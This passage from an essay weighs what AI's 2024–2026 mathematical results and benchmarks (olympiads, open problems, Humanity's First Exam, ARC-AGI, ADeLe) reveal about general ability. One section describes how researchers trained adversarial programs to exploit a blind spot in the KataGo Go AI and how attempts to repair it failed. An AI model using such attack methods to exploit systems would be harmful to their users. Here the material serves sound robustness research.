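Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives some support to the emphasis on data. It suggests that most of the progress in AI software may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

Forethought's reply turns on the difference between skill and recipe. It accepts that trained models generalise badly, and grants that reward-based training still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. But it expects automated AI researchers to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies could then gather the data for each job in a few months, in the same messy form from which people learn. Tom Davidson of Forethought pointed out to Transformer that such learning must be possible, because people do it. A teenager needs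 about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more. (The teenager has also had some sixteen years of looking at roads and riding in cars, so the 20 hours leave out a good deal of preparation.)

Reed had anticipated this, arguing that researchers need a varied set of real problems to judge whether one learning algorithm is better than another, and that a data centre doesn't contain such a set. Forethought answers that it contains at least one real problem, since AI research is itself a real job that the company can observe in full, and that the company would have access to some others. The main dispute is whether those problems are varied enough. AlphaZero is only modest evidence that they are, because its algorithm carried over between games that all took little compute to play and were easy to score. The network design that carried over from text to sound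 and images had to handle greater differences, but developers already had plenty of data for each.

Forethought estimates that missing data will slow progress without stopping it. For example, today's models understand current AI methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them, and no such pages will exist for a method that an AI has just invented. Reed thinks the delays would add up to several years. Even if every employee of the chip-maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed told Transformer, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, reported that experts are already in short supply. The company's environments for resisting malicious instructions, for example, depend on a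 limited pool of specialists in attacking AI systems.

A commenter on Reed's essay doubted that the obstacle would last even if Reed was right about the data. The commenter argued that companies will keep using AI first where it is easy, such as in online software businesses, and that each use will produce more practice data. The commenter also questioned whether generalisation has to improve gradually. Small networks sometimes rely on memorised training examples for a long time and then quite suddenly begin to get new ones right, which researchers call *grokking*. If something similar happened with practice across many jobs, it would be hard to predict from a long record of piecemeal progress.

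## What did AI's successes in mathematics show about its other abilities?

Between July 2024 and November 2026, AI went from just missing a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Companies rarely publish transfer experiments on their best models, so people have often used this record to guess what the models can do in other fields. The strength of this evidence depends on which mathematical tasks the systems had done at each stage.

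### Two olympiads

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal, but they took up to three days on some problems, while students get nine hours for all six.

The result was very uneven across fields. Sanderson told Patel that the system solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds because it solves geometry by brute force. The two problems it missed were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, which Sanderson finds more playful and puzzle-like. The olympiad has six problems from four fields, so some fields come up more often than others in any year. Sanderson thinks that with more geometry in 2024, the systems would have won gold without any change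 in their abilities.

A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, but the companies had prepared them differently. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes Wei as saying that OpenAI's model did not reach this result through a "narrow, task-specific methodology", and Brown as saying that it was not an IMO-specific model. Google's model had more help. Luong and Lockhart wrote that they had trained it further on theorem-proving and other many-step problems, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints on approaching the IMO.

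If two pupils got equal marks in an exam but only one had taken a coaching course for it, a school would treat the other's marks as better evidence of wide ability. Similarly, OpenAI's medal is better evidence than one won by a system built for the contest, provided that OpenAI's statement gives the full picture. It may not, since a developer can train a model on a great deal of contest mathematics without building it for one contest. People can train for many IMO problems too, which Sanderson calls the contest's "dirty secret".

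Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the problems were also a poor test that year. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who puts easy olympiad problems at about 5 and "brutal" ones at 50.

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by grinding through |
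| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it in the obvious way |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it in the obvious way |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it in the obvious way |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

An olympiad usually has two hard problems. This one had one, and only six of the 630 students got full marks on it. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. In May, an earlier version of Google's model had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. So the olympiad showed only that the models' limit was between 25 and 50, and Epoch AI already knew it was at least 30.

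Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer to each problem, and all five proofs were complete, although no program could check a proof written in prose. This reliability on proofs that no program could check had also impressed Nesov. He and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to, because Epoch AI denies that the medals revealed a new level of mathematical reasoning, while Nesov's forecast required only a training method that works when answers are hard to grade.

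Problem 1 shows how a correct answer can mislead people about the ability behind it. It asks about lines that cover a triangle of points. A student notices that one line must run along a side of the triangle and removes it, leaving a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen explains this in one sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. Epoch AI suspects that the models can't picture the triangle. A teacher who sees a student solve Problem 1 can guess that the student would also be good at reading a floor plan. The models' solutions would get the same seven points, but they don't support that guess about the models.

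### From contest problems to open ones

Every olympiad problem has a solution that its setters already know. In 2026 the models began to solve problems that nobody had solved.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the *unit distance conjecture*, which Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős thought possible. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to it.

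People took the disproof as a sign that the new model had an ability older ones lacked, but OpenAI hadn't tested the older ones. The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that Ma gave it little help, only telling it that the conjecture was known to be false, asking for a few profound ideas, and having it pursue one. The first hint probably helped a lot, because mathematicians had mostly been trying to prove the conjecture. Because OpenAI hadn't run the older models as a control, nobody could say how much of the success was due to a better model and how much to someone finally trying the problem on one.

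In September OpenAI solved the *Navier–Stokes problem*, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. The company had its model try all six Millennium problems that were still open, and put most of its computing power into this one when it looked promising. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, 10,000 copies of the model were working on it and exchanging messages by the end. The proof took 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, about a thousand times as much as OpenAI's earlier mathematical results.

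On October 6, the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. One manuscript proves part of the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent groups ran the check and confirmed the proof the next day.

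According to Alpöge's own account in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had a plan to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what Claude can do with an expert who knows roughly where to look than of what it would do alone or with a user who has no such plan.

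### What 372 out of 4,000 means

OpenAI's October release is unusual because it included the number of problems the company had given its model, about 4,000. Most were given with a single prompt, and the average result took about three hours' worth of computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. Dividing the 372 results by 4,000 gives 9.3%.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, are full solutions, and another 27% solve special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Most of the rest are general proofs, so the model wasn't just searching for a single case that breaks a rule.

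In one respect 9.3% is probably too low. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems that the company left out. The numbers hint at this. According to Leech and colleagues, 90 of the solved problems are on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. Suppose that k of those 500 were among the 4,000 attempted, and that each of the 90 counts as one of the 372. Then the success rates are:

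- on problems from the list, 90/k, which is at least 90/500, or 18%
- on all the others, 282/(4,000 − k), which is at most 282/3,500, or 8.1%

Whatever k is, the published rate is more than twice as high for famous problems as for the rest. The simplest explanation is that solutions to obscure problems were less likely to be included in the release. Mathematicians have built more tools around famous problems, which may help a model, but they are unlikely to be that much easier.

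The success rate also depends heavily on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, though they don't say out of how many problems. In September the company said its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. If the 45% refers to those, the model had attempted only about 220. At a 45% rate, it would have solved 1,800 of the 4,000. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had enlarged its evaluation because the model was doing too well on the old problems, so the new ones may have been harder. The company may also have spent less on each. Neither 9% nor 45% is AI's success rate on open problems in general.

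Solving 9% of the problems was a strong result, because nobody had solved any of them before. A mathematician who solved 9% of a list like this, spending three hours on each problem, would be the greatest who ever lived.

But we can't tell from the figure which problems the model failed on. It might have failed on the harder problems in every field, like the beginner among the four cooks, or on nearly everything in certain fields, like the specialist. Its results span number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and the equations of fluids, so it isn't an extreme specialist. To say more than that, we would need to know how many of the 4,000 problems belonged to each field. Fifty solutions in number theory would be excellent out of a hundred attempts but rather weak out of a thousand. Some failures may also have only needed more effort, since the model got about three hours per result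 here, while the Navier–Stokes proof took far more.

### Which successes people hear about

Before October, reports of AI's mathematical successes usually omitted how many problems the AI had tried. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel how misleading this could be. By then AI had solved about 50 of the many problems that Erdős left behind, and on social media it seemed to be solving decades-old problems one after another. But in systematic studies, AI tools solved only about 1 or 2% of the problems they tried. Tao explained that AI can make attempts on a huge scale and people then "pick the winners".

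According to Epoch AI, roughly 680 Erdős problems were still open in August. If a company tries a model on all of them and it solves 1 to 2%, the company has 7 to 14 solutions to announce. Someone who reads the announcements and then tries the model on a problem of their own choice will probably find that it fails.

Almost all of the 50 solved problems had also been neglected. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and hardly anyone had written about them. The solutions often combined an obscure technique with an existing result. Tao compared the AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, placed among walls of unknown height. They can clear all the low walls that nobody had tried, but they can't yet climb halfway up a high one, hold on and continue from there.

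The same question came up in August, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra had solved ten major problems. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Brown acknowledged that attempts on other problems had failed, but OpenAI didn't say which ones. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, called this "a numerator without a denominator". Within 24 hours, Alpöge had reproduced about half of the results with Claude Fable, which was already publicly available. Marcus wondered whether OpenAI's real advance was finding which open problems this sort of search could solve. Once someone publishes that list, other models can do well on it too.

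Selection of this kind explains less of what happened later. Ninety of the problems solved in October were on a list of important problems, which are rarely neglected. Selection explains the solution of the Riemann hypothesis even less well. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that until then, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI decades before any AI could attempt it, so they couldn't have chosen it because a model had just solved it.

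Yudkowsky is right about this, but naming a problem in advance removes only one kind of selection. It makes the proof better evidence about other hard problems *in mathematics*. People still chose to look at mathematics, and AI developers have worked especially hard on it. If people had named ten signs of advanced AI in ten different fields and all of them had appeared, that would be much better evidence of general ability.

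A list of failures would also need careful interpretation. In September, OpenAI's model tried six problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and solved only Navier–Stokes. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within eleven weeks, so the earlier failure didn't show that the problem was beyond AI's ability.

### Solving problems and inventing them

All of these successes are in one part of mathematics, finding answers to problems that someone had already stated. The critic in the online exchange had objected that much of mathematics consists of choosing questions and inventing definitions. Solving open problems, however hard, doesn't answer that objection. Tao similarly distinguishes solving open problems from building theory.

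Sanderson quoted a saying to Patel that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones come up with conjectures, and the greatest come up with definitions. But nobody can score a definition. A model's disproof of a famous conjecture gives its developer a newsworthy result, whereas if a model came up with a really good conjecture, the developer could only assure people that everyone thinks it is good.

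Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, shows how long it can take to find out whether a mathematical idea is important. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and wanted one for the fifth. In the 18th century Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied what happens to certain expressions when one swaps their variables, but this didn't solve the problem. About fifty years later Niels Abel proved that no such formula exists, and Évariste Galois saw that the problem was really about symmetry. Reviewers rejected Galois's papers. After he died, it took twenty years for another mathematician to see value in his notes, and about twenty more for anyone to write up the theory in a modern form. Physicists found some of its most important uses in the 20th century.

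A program that rewarded useful ideas would have given Lagrange and Galois no reward, and most human experts gave them none either. Sanderson expects that if AI becomes good at this part of mathematics, the evidence will be mathematicians gradually starting to say that a model helped them decide what to work on, rather than a benchmark score. We may therefore underestimate AI's ability here as easily as overestimate it.

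### What people concluded

Patel had once suggested that an olympiad gold medal would be a sign of AGI, but in June 2026 Patel agreed that AI had won gold and was still not AGI. Patel and Sanderson then discussed whether a much greater mathematical proof would be such a sign, and Patel admitted to moving the goalposts.

Sanderson thought that if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, what this showed about its other abilities would depend on what the proof was like. He described three ways an AI might prove it.

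An AI working on the Riemann hypothesis might connect two distant fields. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and in the 1970s the number theorist Hugh Montgomery worked out a formula for their spacing. When the physicist Freeman Dyson heard about it in conversation, he recognised the formula from research on the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A model trained on both subjects should be able to find such a link without a chance conversation. But this ability is of little use in office tasks such as video editing, where an AI's poor results have causes other than missing a link between distant fields.

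An AI might instead build a new theory, as mathematicians did before they could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof links two large theories that took generations to develop, and nobody could have asked the right question before both existed. Sanderson said that an AI able to do this would be so intelligent that it would be surprising if the ability didn't show up in the rest of the economy.

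An AI might instead work harder than any person could and produce a thousand-page chain of reasoning from which nobody learns much. Sanderson didn't say what this would imply about other work. Presumably it would be evidence that the AI can work through very long tasks, which is useful in many jobs, but not that it has good judgment.

The proof that arrived in November fits the first and third descriptions best so far. Alpöge set out to combine two different ideas, one of them new, and describes the argument as a descendant of one that an earlier mathematician, Stepanov, used on a related problem. The proof draws on an "astounding amount" of existing mathematics, and 17 million lines is a lot of work. It may also contain new theory. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's partial result had used mostly familiar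 ideas, but at first glance the new proof was completely different. Sanderson's test doesn't give a clear answer about office work until mathematicians have worked through the proof.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open whether the proof is a sign that AI is very close to superintelligence. The intelligence the proof required may instead not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

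Marcus had been arguing for the second view since at least January 2025. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he wrote that people were committing the *fallacy of composition*, concluding that something is true of a whole because it is true of a part. They saw that Astra was great at some kinds of mathematics and concluded that it would be great at all mathematics, all science, or everything. He compared this with people, who can be brilliant at mathematics but bad at writing or at understanding others.

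The comparison with people is weaker than Marcus suggests. Mathematical talent doesn't guarantee other talents, but it makes them more likely, and most of those who were excited about Astra could have based their case on that weaker claim. Marcus's other argument is better because it gives a reason why mathematics in particular should be misleading. Developers can check answers and generate unlimited practice problems in mathematics, which they can't do for military strategy.

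Patel had argued in June that for AI to learn a task quickly, the task has to be not only easy to check but also "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. This was Patel's explanation for why AI had been slow to learn to use a computer, even though computer use is as easy to check as mathematics, for example by whether an online order arrives. A developer can copy a programming project a hundred times and see which attempt works. But a shopping website will block a program that tries to check out a thousand times, and a trader can't replay the same day in the market.

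By November Patel expected AIs to be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, according to the podcast The Long Game. Patel's essay appeared on November 13, a week before the Riemann proof, so the earlier results in mathematics had been enough for Patel to expect this. Patel argued that automated AI research would lead to such AIs, so the argument didn't require the models that did this mathematics to be able to do everything else already. In *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, Buntz quotes Patel as saying that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers might be "only a couple of months away".

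This depends on AI research being enough like mathematics. By Patel's own standard from June, part of it is. The researcher Andrej Karpathy has had AI agents edit a short program that trains a small language model, and keep any change that makes the training faster. An agent can repeat that all day. Another researcher, Eric Jang, did something similar with a Go program and found that the agents were good at running experiments but bad at giving up on dead ends. Training a full-size model costs far too much to repeat a thousand times, and deciding which experiments are worth running is closer to what Lagrange did than to solving an olympiad problem. So the record in mathematics is good evidence about some of an AI researcher's work but little evidence about the rest.

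### How the 2025 forecast turned out

Nesov's forecast after the 2025 medals was more modest than Patel's. It covered only other technical problems, and excluded those that take people a long time and depend on new, specialised ideas.

The forecast did best in subjects close to mathematics. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. It also included a theoretically faster method for multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing, though nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes the physicist Isaac Kim, who said the release contained "a shocking list of problems" in quantum information and quantum computing. These results matter to computer scientists and physicists, but they are all proofs, so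 they show less range in the models' abilities than the names of the fields suggest.

Programming is a better test because a program has to work, not just be provable. By November 2026 the best models could do software tasks that take a person about a week, up from a couple of hours in the summer of 2025. AI has also succeeded in computer security. In April Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security holes. The Intrinsic Perspective adds that older models could also find Anthropic's main example with a thorough enough search, so search effort accounts for part of the success, as it did with the unit distance problem.

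The results in AI research are mixed. By October OpenAI's agents could complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, but none of the new AI tests that models designed for METR was useful. All of this is technical work by the same generation of models that solved the 372 problems.

Models lagged further behind on work that doesn't produce a proof or program, though Nesov had made no claims about such work. In June Patel described an attempt by the researcher Andy Matuschak and a collaborator to get models to write good flashcards for studying. They tried elaborate instructions and extra training but couldn't get it to work. Patel thought this was because writing a good card depends on guessing what a reader will have in mind when they see it again three months later. He contrasted the failure with talk of AI improving itself within a year.

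By late 2026 models could solve many other kinds of technical problem, as Nesov had forecast, but they could not yet solve most of them as well as they solved problems in mathematics. It is less clear whether *similar training* was the reason. Companies don't disclose enough to show whether they reused the method behind the mathematics medals for programming and security or developed separate ones, and users couldn't tell which from using the models.

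Nesov was wrong about the exception because he underestimated what AI could do without continual learning. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis for about 90 and 167 years, and people expected that solving them would take new ideas. Nesov thought a model would need continual learning for problems like these. OpenAI may have found a substitute, since 10,000 agents that pass each other messages for 88 hours can accumulate much shared knowledge without any of them learning permanently. Claude had Alpöge's help. If workarounds like these are enough for the hardest problems in mathematics, the lack of continual learning may be a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2025, at least where someone can check the answer.

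## How can one tell whether a success covers a domain or only part of it?

OpenAI's 372 results don't show which kinds of problem the model fails on. Nobody has a full list of mathematical tasks to sample at random, so AI researchers look for such gaps with less direct methods, each similar to a way a restaurant owner could test a new cook. The owner could order the same dish several times, send in a customer who tries to make the cook fail, or ask for a dish that nobody has made before. The owner could also work out what each dish requires and compare that with the cook's record, or watch the cook work.

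### Asking again, slightly differently

One right answer may be due to luck or to wording that happens to suit the system. A tester can check for both by asking the question again and by changing details that shouldn't matter.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark built on this idea. It has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, so one wrong answer in sixteen loses the credit (Faisal, 2026,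 *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. Under the strict rule, they averaged 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the strict rule, while the weakest model got credit for 18.6% of the families.

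These figures also show that Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few families. If they had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families, and it did much better than that. Even in the families where it made mistakes, it was usually right. About 2.2% of its answers were wrong, and they came from at least 7.6% of the families, so on average it was wrong at most 29% of the time in those families. Astra is therefore erratic on a few kinds of question, where asking again would usually help, and dependable on the rest.

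Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. But image questions also led to about twice as many errors per question as text questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, divides the perception errors by type, with 31% of the wrong answers misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% miscounting objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

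Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd to a reader. The 85.8% therefore doesn't measure how reliably models answer easy questions in general. The models would probably do much better on easy questions chosen without these filters.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a distinction from software engineering between tests that find faults and tests that estimate how reliable a product will be for particular users under particular conditions. A test with representative questions may find fewer new faults but is better evidence of reliability. Humanity's First Exam is mainly good at finding faults. An accountant who wants to know how often a model misreads invoices should test it on a random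 sample of real invoices.

People aren't perfect on the exam either. At least three of four human raters got each original question right, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt. A person who erred randomly at that rate would get all sixteen answers right in only about a fifth of the families. People's mistakes aren't purely random, though. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, retested people on questions they had got wrong and found moderate consistency between their first and second answers. So a system that scores below 100% may still be as consistent as a person.

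Repetition can rule out luck, but it can't rule out narrowness, since sixteen good lemon tarts in a row are still all desserts.

### Searching for a weakness

A tester can also train an opponent solely to make the system fail, rather than wait for it to fail on ordinary tasks.

The best-known case is KataGo, a free Go program that learned mostly by self-play and plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues described their attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first posted in 2022. It worked as follows:

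1. They took a fixed copy of KataGo that could no longer learn.
2. They trained a second program by having it play against that copy again and again, and rewarded it only for winning.
3. The second program never had to play well against anyone else, so it could specialise in KataGo's mistakes.

Their first opponent won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules gave the opponent the win. Go players objected that this wasn't a real weakness at Go. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained again, and the new opponent found a more serious weakness. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

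This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. The opponent's other moves were often poor. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used the same method to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without help from a computer during play.

Ordinary testing would have missed this weakness because good players rarely build such rings, so KataGo could win thousands of games against professionals without one appearing. Whether KataGo has mastered Go therefore depends on whether "Go" means the games people normally play or every game the rules allow.

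The attempts to repair KataGo are even more informative, because they test whether it could learn the general idea from examples. Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added positions with rings to its training. Tseng and colleagues trained the program against a series of attackers, each trained to beat its latest version. They also built a program with a different network design, in case the old design caused the weakness. The defences often worked against the attacks they had been trained on, but new attackers trained by Tseng and colleagues won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the version trained on a series of attackers, and 78% against the one with the new design.

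Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous. A strong human player who lost this way would probably understand the danger after a few games. KataGo's continued vulnerability is a good reason to distrust a developer's claim that a weakness is gone if the system has only passed the tests that exposed it and no one has searched for new attacks.

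A successful attack proves that a gap exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker had too little computing power or looked in the wrong place. The attacker also needs a clear way to tell when the system has failed. A game of Go ends with a clear winner, but someone attacking a model that writes legal memos would have to know which memos were wrong.

An attack also doesn't show how much a gap matters. KataGo's weakness makes almost no difference to someone who uses it to review their own games, but it would matter a great deal in a tournament with prize money.

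### Setting a new kind of task

Repeated trials and attacks test a system on a task it has already practised, whereas the ARC-AGI puzzles test whether it can do something unfamiliar. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, in the paper that defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

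| Version | What the solver has to do | An early AI score | A later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few examples | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combine rules, or apply them according to context | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explore a game without being told its rules or goal | Below 1% (spring 2026) | 100%, or 81.2% with standard software (December 2026) |

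ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20%, mainly by trying combinations of hand-written operations on the grids. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, wrote that the benchmark had shown that "AI reasoning systems" had arrived. But OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so the format was not new to it.

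ARC-AGI-2 then showed how much that success left out. Its puzzles often require several rules at once, or a rule that changes with the context. OpenAI's public version of o3 scored about 3% on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24% among the 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest. It describes that year's main idea as the *refinement loop*, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle, using feedback on how well each attempt works.

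In December 2026, four teams passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to his press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

A system that is obviously not general can get a partial score on these puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that has no neural network and searches for short programs that describe the grids. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the leading 2025 entries' scores on the private set, which were about the same. ARC-AGI-2 is a little like chess in that a clever search does better than the puzzles' reputation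 would suggest.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out how the game works, decide what to aim for and plan. People can solve all the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two of the best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored below 1% that spring.

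Just over five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. That result depended on software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, it scored 62.7%.

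With the standard software, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the highest setting. With special software that preserved its reasoning, it scored above 98% at both. So Astra could apparently work out nearly all the games, but often lost track of what it had worked out. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the special software and 70.3% with the standard one, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. On Humanity's First Exam, however, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Fable 5.2, getting credit for 92.4% of the families compared with 73.7%. Adapting to a new game and reading a picture reliably seem to be fairly separate abilities.

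OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at GPT-6 Astra's launch that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time. But Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said the foundation had made clear from the start that a perfect score on its benchmark would not prove AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers' reason is that closed, predictable puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

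Other results for the same model support that caution. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, and that it fell in the ranking on a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported that the model scored 41.4% on business workflows that span several applications. A model can therefore learn strange games faster than people do and still fail most of a set of ordinary office tasks.

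The main weakness of this method is that a kind of task is new only until a version of it comes out. Developers can then make thousands of similar puzzles and train on them, even if the test puzzles stay secret. Chollet and colleagues found signs of such familiarity in 2025. They gave a Google model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, and its reasoning referred to the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. So nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from a better ability to learn new games and how much came from practice on similar ones. The first scores after a launch are the best evidence of how models handle unfamiliar tasks, and those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were very low.

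The designers also have to choose what kind of novelty to test. Every version so far has had rules that a solver could discover and a result that a program could check. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas. If models fail it at first, that will reveal another part of general ability that the first three versions didn't cover.

### Rating what each task demands

The restaurant owner could also look for a pattern in the cook's record. If every failed dish needed quick decisions over high heat, and every successful one needed exact weighing, the owner could predict that the cook can bake bread but will burn a steak.

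ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, applies this idea to language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). It has four steps:

1. The researchers wrote descriptions of 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning, understanding other minds, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual a task is. Level 0 on a scale means that a task doesn't demand that ability at all, and level 5 means that it demands a great deal.
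2. A language model used the descriptions to rate each question on every scale.
3. The researchers tested other models on the questions and plotted how often each succeeded at each level. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. They trained a small program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly.

The experiment used ratings of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and the results of 15 models. Predictions of whether a model would answer a question correctly were right about 88% of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs a comparison, because if a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time.

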